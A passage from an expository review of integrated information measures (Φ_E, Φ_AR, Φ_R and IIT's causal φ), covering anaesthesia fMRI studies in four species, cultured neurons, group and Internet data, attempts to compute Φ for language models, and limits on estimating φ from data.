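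In the two-node system for which Φ_E became negative, each node responds equally to both nodes, so all four quantities are the same and Φ_R is the information of the whole minus that of one node. With independent noise this is 0.511 − 0.212 = 0.30 nats, and with a noise correlation of 0.9 it is 0.511 − 0.479 = 0.03 nats. As the nodes become copies of each other, Φ_R approaches zero, while Φ_E approaches −0.511 nats.

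Luppi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the minimum rule, which compares amounts of information but not their content. Two regions may carry equal amounts of information about different things. The rule also gives an upper bound on redundancy, and because Φ_R adds redundancy back, using this bound gives the highest Φ_R.

This can mislead. Consider a system of two unconnected nodes, where each node's value is half its previous value plus noise, and the noise in the two nodes has a correlation of 0.9. Φ_E is zero, as it is with independent noise. But the shared noise makes each node's past correlate with the other's present, and the smallest lagged mutual information is 0.113 nats. Φ_R is therefore 0.113 nats, even though neither node influences the other. Brain regions often share inputs, so a positive Φ_R between two of them does not establish that they interact.

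### Four species under anaesthesia

Luppi and colleagues applied Φ_R to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through slow changes in blood oxygenation. They computed it for every pair of brain regions and averaged the results. A pair can be divided in only one way, so this method needs no search over partitions and no normalising factor.

The data came from 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The people received sevoflurane, the macaques received sevoflurane, propofol or ketamine, and the marmosets received sevoflurane, propofol or isoflurane. Ten of the mice were awake, 19 received halothane, and 14 received a light combination of medetomidine and isoflurane. Φ_R was lower under anaesthesia than during wakefulness in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was medetomidine–isoflurane in mice. In the human volunteers, larger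 doses lowered Φ_R more, and it rose again when they recovered.

In a second set of macaque scans, researchers separated the presence of a drug from its effect on behaviour by stimulating the central thalamus through an implanted electrode while propofol continued to flow. The central thalamus lies deep in the brain and has wide connections to the cortex. The animals became responsive and Φ_R rose, and both effects were largest at the higher voltage. High-voltage stimulation of a control site in the ventrolateral thalamus had no detectable effect on Φ_R. Low-voltage stimulation there produced a small but significant rise in Φ_R even though the animal did not wake. All the control-site scans came from one macaque.

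Luppi and colleagues also computed the uncorrected measure. They used the Gaussian formula, so their Φ_2008 is Φ_AR, and the study is a direct test of Φ_AR on brain data. Φ_AR failed it:

| Change under anaesthesia | Φ_R | Φ_AR | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | fell, then recovered | none | fell, did not recover |
| Macaques | fell | none | none |
| Marmosets | fell | rose | none |
| Mice | fell with halothane only | rose | rose in one condition |

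Φ_AR was also negative in several of the datasets, especially the one with thalamic stimulation, so negative values are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

Luppi and colleagues then tested how well the measures predict a macaque's score on an arousal scale from 0 (unresponsive) to 11 (fully alert). They used dominance analysis, which divides the variance a regression explains among its predictors. Φ_R, Φ_AR, causal density and net information flow together explained 57 per cent of the variance in arousal. Φ_R accounted for 51 per cent of that, or about 29 per cent of all the variance. Net information flow, which measures how far transfer in one direction exceeds transfer in the other, came second with less than half of Φ_R's share. When they added ordinary correlation between regions as a fifth predictor, Φ_R's share was 46 per cent and correlation's was 15 per cent. These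 percentages are less precise than they look, because the 156 scanning runs came from very few animals and runs from the same animal are not independent.

### What the fall consists of

Φ_R is Φ_AR plus a redundancy term, the smallest lagged mutual information between two regions. The corrected measure succeeds because of this term. In humans and macaques, Φ_AR showed no significant change, so the fall in Φ_R came mainly from the redundancy. In marmosets, Φ_AR rose, so the redundancy must have fallen by more than Φ_R did.

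This does not make the result an artefact. According to the decomposition, synergy and transfer fell along with redundancy, and Φ_AR missed this because it takes the difference between them. But a general loss of predictability would produce much the same result. If anaesthesia made the fMRI signal noisier or made it fluctuate faster, the present would carry less information about the past everywhere, and Φ_R and the redundancy could both fall without any specific loss of integration. Anaesthetics also affect blood flow, which fMRI depends on. Luppi and colleagues corrected for estimation bias by subtracting values computed from surrogate signals with no link between past and present, and the results hardly changed, but that correction does not address a general loss of predictability. A useful control would be to add the total time-delayed mutual information to the regression and see how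 much of Φ_R's share remained.

Averaging over pairs also departs from IIT's definition. Suppose a brain of 100 regions consisted of two unrelated halves of 50. Its Φ across the MIB would be zero, but 2,450 of its 4,950 pairs would lie within one half or the other and could keep the average well above zero. Luppi and colleagues suggest treating the average as a lower bound on global integration, but it cannot be one if integration is defined as Φ across the MIB. To check larger groups, they drew 2,000 random sets of six regions and split each into two groups of three, at random rather than at the minimum cut. The differences between wakefulness and anaesthesia became larger, and the fall became significant in both groups of anaesthetised mice.

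The falls were most common in visual, sensory and motor cortex, and tended to be larger where the gene *PVALB*, a marker of certain inhibitory neurons, is more active. The rank correlation between the change in Φ_R and the gene's activity was −0.40 across human cortical regions and −0.61 across macaque ones. In computer models of human, macaque and mouse brains, strengthening inhibition according to the gene's real distribution gave a Φ_R 2 to 7 per cent lower than strengthening it according to randomised maps, a small but detectable effect. In a model of thalamic stimulation, stimulating the control site raised Φ_R nearly as much as stimulating the central thalamus, which did not happen in the animals.

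Other measures also fall under anaesthesia. Net information flow followed much the same pattern as Φ_R across the four species. Earlier work found a similar fall and recovery in the difference between integration and segregation in human brain networks, a measure that does not use information theory. A fall in Φ_R is therefore evidence that the brain has changed state, but not that integrated information is the property that matters for consciousness. All the comparisons also use responsiveness as the sign of consciousness, but Luppi and colleagues note that an animal may fail to respond because it is cut off from its senses or unable to move.

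### Neurons in a dish

Φ_R can also change in experiments that don't manipulate consciousness. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, grew rat cortical neurons on chips with thousands of electrodes. In 27 experiments on 12 cultures, they delivered patterns of electrical pulses generated by two hidden sources, across 100 sessions of 256 trials each. The neurons gradually came to respond differently to the two sources.

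Mayama and colleagues computed Φ_R for every pair of responsive electrodes, using the same minimum rule as Luppi and colleagues, and treated the values as the strengths of links in a network. The strength of a cut dividing the network in two is the sum of the link strengths across it, and a fast algorithm can find the weakest cut exactly, even with about 900 electrodes. Mayama and colleagues call this sum a proxy for integrated information. It is not the same as the Φ_R between the two sides, each taken as a whole.

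The proxy rose in the early sessions, then declined or levelled off, ending slightly above its starting value. Across sessions, it had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much each stimulus changes the network's estimate of the hidden sources, but only 0.38 with the accuracy of those estimates. Unless one already believes the cultures are conscious, these results are a reason not to interpret a rise or fall in Φ_R as a change in consciousness without other evidence.

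## Measuring Φ in computer networks and language models

Φ_E and Φ_AR require only time-varying signals, so researchers can compute them for systems that are not generally thought to be conscious. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied them to groups of people and computers. They reasoned that a good group resembles a network with high Φ, because its members do different things but respond to one another.

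### Work groups, Wikipedia and the Internet

| System | Measure | What counts as active | Time step | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-person work groups | Φ_E across the MIB | speaking or typing | 200 ms of speech, or one line of chat | correlation of 0.370 with collective intelligence |
| Wikipedia editors | Φ_AR, each editor a separate part | making an edit | one edit | higher for better articles |
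| Internet traffic | Φ_AR, each machine a separate part | sending data | 100 ms | rose over six years |

The work groups came from an earlier experiment in which 68 groups did tasks ranging from brainstorming to logic puzzles. Collective intelligence is the statistical factor that best summarises a group's scores on all the tasks. With a correlation of 0.370, Φ_E accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance in collective intelligence, or 8 per cent without a single borderline outlier. Some groups talked face to face, while the others could only type. For the face-to-face groups, Engel and Malone used a lag of two seconds, where average Φ_E peaked.

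Φ_E cannot be positive for the groups that typed. Each line of chat has one author, so if three of the four members didn't write it, the fourth did. Three members therefore carry all the information that four do. Separating the fourth member from the other three gives φ = −I, where I is the information that the fourth member's turns carry about their own past turns, and I is never negative. The MIB is the cut with the lowest φ/K, so Φ_E is at most zero. A higher Φ_E in these groups can only mean a smaller excess of redundancy over synergy. Engel and Malone standardised the scores within each condition before pooling them, which hides the sign.

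For Wikipedia, they examined edits to 999 articles in the 30, 60 and 90 days before an article's quality rating changed. Many articles had too many editors to search all two-part cuts, so they treated each editor as a separate part. Among articles with at most 14 editors, this version had a correlation of 0.83 with the value across the MIB. Φ_AR was higher for higher-rated articles after they controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor.

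The coding also makes Φ_AR undefined. Exactly one editor is active at each step, so the editors' values always add up to 1. This makes the determinant of their covariance matrix zero, and the formula for Φ_AR then divides zero by zero. Software may still return a number, but it depends partly on rounding error. Dropping one editor fixes the problem. Engel and Malone dropped the 5 per cent of editors with the least variance, repeatedly if necessary, but only when the software returned no value or one they considered impossible. This happened in 19.5 per cent of cases.

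They treated every negative value as impossible because IIT's original Φ cannot be negative. But Φ_AR can be negative, as the simulated networks showed, and a negative value reflects redundancy. Removing members until the value turns positive therefore changes the group instead of correcting an error.

The Internet data came from a monitor on a commercial backbone link in San Jose. Engel and Malone analysed one minute of traffic roughly every six months. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent data in each period, so they drew 100 samples of 100 machines and averaged the results. Φ_AR rose over time with three sampling methods that followed the links between machines, but not when they picked machines at random. They adjusted for a hardware upgrade that lowered the values partway through.

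A minute of traffic gives only 600 time points for 100 machines, and with so few points even unrelated signals seem to predict one another. For independent Gaussian signals, the expected estimate of Φ_AR would be about 10 nats with 100 machines and about 8 nats with 90, although the true value is zero. Initially, 67 per cent of the Internet cases gave invalid values, and Engel and Malone again dropped the machines with the least variance. If the number of nearly idle machines changed over the years, the error also changed, which could create a trend in the estimates.

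Engel and Malone assumed that their data were stationary without testing this. They acknowledged that simpler metrics, including the correlations and information quantities used to compute Φ, might predict group performance equally well. They did not compare Φ with these metrics, so the results do not show that integration accounts for Φ's ability to predict performance.

### Where a language model's randomness comes from

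A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Barrett and Seth point out that Φ_E is undefined for deterministic systems because, unlike Φ_DM, it adds no randomness of its own. This is an obstacle to applying Φ_E to a language model's internal activations, which otherwise seem well suited to it because a researcher can record all of them without noise.

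A trained model has fixed weights. Li (2025) notes in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* that the same input gives the same internal representations on every run. The randomness that Φ_E needs must therefore come from outside the network, either from varying the input texts or from randomly sampling each next token. Barrett and Seth did not discuss language models, but their definition implies that the resulting Φ_E would describe the model and its inputs together.

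A system's inputs can give it a positive Φ_E even when its parts don't interact. For example, two unconnected units that only pass on what they receive have a Φ_E of 0.288 nats if their inputs are the two signals from the first example of Φ_E, each of which drives the other. If the inputs are independent noise, Φ_E is zero. A language model does far more than pass on its input, but text has strong regularities, and a researcher would need to separate their contribution to Φ_E from the model's.

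Layer size is also an obstacle. In three of the four models Li studied, each layer represents a token with 4,096 numbers. Computing Φ_AR for a whole layer would require estimating about 25 million separate variances and covariances from text whose statistics stay constant.

### Li's test of IIT on model representations

Li used the causal Φ of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 instead of Barrett and Seth's measures. Li gave language models people's answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend, and tested whether answers that human graders had scored higher would produce higher Φ. The models were LLaMA3.1-8B, LLaMA3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

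The procedure had four main steps:

1. Feed the question and the answer to the model, and represent each token of the answer by a weighted average of the question's tokens, with more weight on those most similar to it.
2. Reduce the thousands of dimensions to four with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Turn each of the four into an on–off signal, on when it exceeds its own average, which gives 16 possible states.
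4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and use the resulting table of transition probabilities to calculate Φ.

Single answers were too short for this, so Li joined several together and had other language models write extra versions of them. Li then searched for the combinations that best met IIT's requirement of memoryless dynamics.

Li set three criteria for a potential sign of consciousness. Φ had to rise with the score on more than 80 per cent of the questions in a task, the difference had to be statistically significant, and an IIT measure had to predict the scores better than a simple summary built from the first and last tokens of the same series. No case met all three criteria when Li shuffled the order in which the answers were joined, but two cases did when Li shuffled the order of the dimensions. Both were in the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B, on the same task.

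The two cases, which Li calls a tentative indication, are weak evidence. If the shuffle puts the dimensions in the same new order for every token, it should change neither the principal components nor Φ, so it cannot explain the success. Li also tried many combinations of model, layer, task and version of IIT, and a few would probably pass by chance. Li cautions that meeting all three criteria would not show that the representations are conscious, and describes the four-node network as a hypothetical construct.

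Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to language models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies integrated information decomposition, the framework behind Φ_R, to components of the models. One of its quantities is the persistent redundancy that Φ_R adds back to Φ_E. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* trains a model with a reward based on intrinsic information, which is part of IIT's later Φ, calculated for each token the model produces. It treats Φ itself as impractical to compute at this scale and does not take a high reward as evidence that the model is conscious.

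### What a system did and what it could do

Whether a reliable Φ_E for a language model would matter to IIT depends on a disagreement that goes back to 2011. Barrett and Seth describe Φ_E as a measure of a process, because it uses the states the system actually went through. IIT treats consciousness as a capacity, which depends on what the system would do from every state it could be in. Barrett and Seth saw their measure as closer to the view of the psychologist William James, who thought of consciousness as a process. On that view, the level of consciousness stays constant as long as the statistics of brain activity do, and changes when they change.

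IIT and Φ_E differ on silent neurons. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) states IIT's prediction that a neuron contributes to consciousness even while inactive, provided it could fire. If something disables the neuron, the contribution disappears. But a neuron that stays silent throughout a recording carries no information, so Φ_E, like any measure based only on that recording, is the same whether or not the neuron could fire.

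Li's study falls between the two views because Li used formulas from IIT but took the transition probabilities from observed sequences of tokens. Marshall and colleagues require probabilities that correspond to systematic manipulation, in which an experimenter sets the system to each state and observes what follows. A table of observed transitions can differ from one obtained this way, especially for states that rarely occur.

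Marshall and colleagues argue against conscious computers by comparing a system of four binary units with a 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer has registers, a program and a clock, and takes eight updates to work out each new state of the smaller system. Both go through the same sequence of states, but the four units form one integrated whole, while the computer has an integrated information of zero and breaks up into 24 small systems, each with a low Φ. The computer's causal structure hardly changes when it simulates a different system, and grouping its units into larger components does not make it match the system it simulates.

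According to IIT, a program does not make a computer conscious, however intelligent its output, because consciousness depends on the physical machine. The four-unit system was fully integrated, but simulating it on a conventional computer did not make the computer fully integrated. The same reasoning applies to language models on conventional hardware. Critics often argue instead that these models are not conscious because the network is feed-forward, with information passing through its layers in one direction. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, could be conscious.

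They mention Φ_E as one of several heuristics for integrated information. They argue that these heuristics cannot reliably test IIT because nobody has systematically checked them against Φ as the theory defines it. They also say the heuristics have useful properties such as positivity, but Φ_E can be negative.

In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue that a fundamental physical quantity must have a definite value for every physical system, and that the Φ of IIT 3.0 does not. Like Φ_DM, it is undefined for continuous signals without exact limits and for systems with memory. It also requires a distance between states. Counting the elements that differ works for on–off elements, but elements with more than two possible values allow several equally valid distances.

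Memory is a worse problem for IIT 3.0's Φ than for Φ_DM, because IIT 3.0 defines Φ as the maximum over all ways of dividing a system into elements, states and time steps. If the system has memory under even one of these divisions, the maximum is undefined. Searching all of them is also infeasible for any real physical system, which is one reason critics consider the theory hard to test.

IIT 4.0 measures information differently, so the objection about distances does not directly apply to it. But Marshall and colleagues still work with discrete binary units and a table of transition probabilities. A digital computer seems to suit these requirements better than a brain does, because its designers specify the on–off elements and update rules that determine the table. However, the voltages in a computer are continuous, and a theory about physical systems needs a reason to ignore them.

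Barrett and Mediano do not offer Φ_E as a replacement. A recording cannot show everything a system could have done, since the system's statistics might change the moment the recording stops. They accept that researchers can test whether the practical measures correlate with consciousness, but warn against treating those measures as approximations of a fundamental Φ.

### A feed-forward chain and its recurrent twin

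A system can have a positive Φ_E even though its causal Φ, the measure used in IIT, is zero. One example is the open chain in Barrett and Seth's simulations, where each element drives the next and there is no feedback. Its Φ_E is 0.0323 nats, because the present state of a later element carries information about the past state of an earlier one. Its causal Φ is zero because later versions of IIT count a system as integrated only if each side of a cut affects the other.

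This disagreement comes from a change in IIT's idea of integration, not from the distinction between process and capacity. Barrett and Seth also computed their continuous version of Φ_DM for the chain and got exactly the same value, 0.0323. The 2008 measure already assumed that every past state was possible, yet it counted one-way influence as integration. A positive Φ_E therefore does not imply a positive causal Φ, even with unlimited data.

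In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study whether experiments could establish the causal quantity, which they write φ. They built a recurrent network, in which signals return to earlier units, from four noisy binary units. This network has a φ of 0.28 bits. They also built a feed-forward chain with a φ of zero that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output tests at the chosen delay can tell the two apart. They prove that every recurrent network has such a feed-forward counterpart. However, recording one internal unit favours the correct network by odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four does so after about four.

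Incomplete recordings can leave φ almost entirely undetermined. In one four-unit network, He and colleagues left one unit unrecorded and found that the same one-step data were compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. Any valid 95 per cent confidence interval must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, while the largest φ possible for four units is 1.21 bits. Brain recordings miss most neurons, and Li kept only four dimensions out of thousands, so neither can be assumed to determine the φ of the underlying system.

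Even with complete access to a network, φ is unstable in the same way as Φ_E. Its normalising factor is the number of severed connections, so φ jumps when the minimum switches between two cuts that sever different numbers of connections. In one network, an arbitrarily small change in one unit's reliability lowers φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. He and his colleagues found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks, and 99 per cent of them changed φ by at least a quarter. Even an excellent model of the network may give the wrong φ. Some of their fitted models predicted the network's transitions almost perfectly, yet 1 per cent of the fits gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20 per cent.

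He and colleagues' solution is to stop estimating φ and test a one-sided claim instead, such as "φ is greater than 0.5 bits". The difficulty of the test depends on D*, the information that one trial provides, under the best experimental design, for separating the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test with error probability α needs on average at least

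log(1/α) / D*

trials. Near one cliff, D* is 0.594 h², where h is the distance to the cliff. At a distance of 0.01 and an error probability of 5 per cent, this gives a minimum of about 50,000 trials, and halving the distance makes it four times as many. It does not help that φ exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, because a nearly identical network on the other side of the cliff falls below it.

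Such tests are practical for small networks, away from points where φ changes abruptly. He and colleagues needed a median of 39,000 observed transitions to establish that φ exceeded 1.004 bits in a four-unit network. They also tested 223 claims about which components of language models carry out a task or produce a refusal, and confirmed 220. These models had up to 7.6 billion parameters, and the claims could be tested by replacing internal activations and observing the effect on the output. They tested φ itself only in networks of four or five units.
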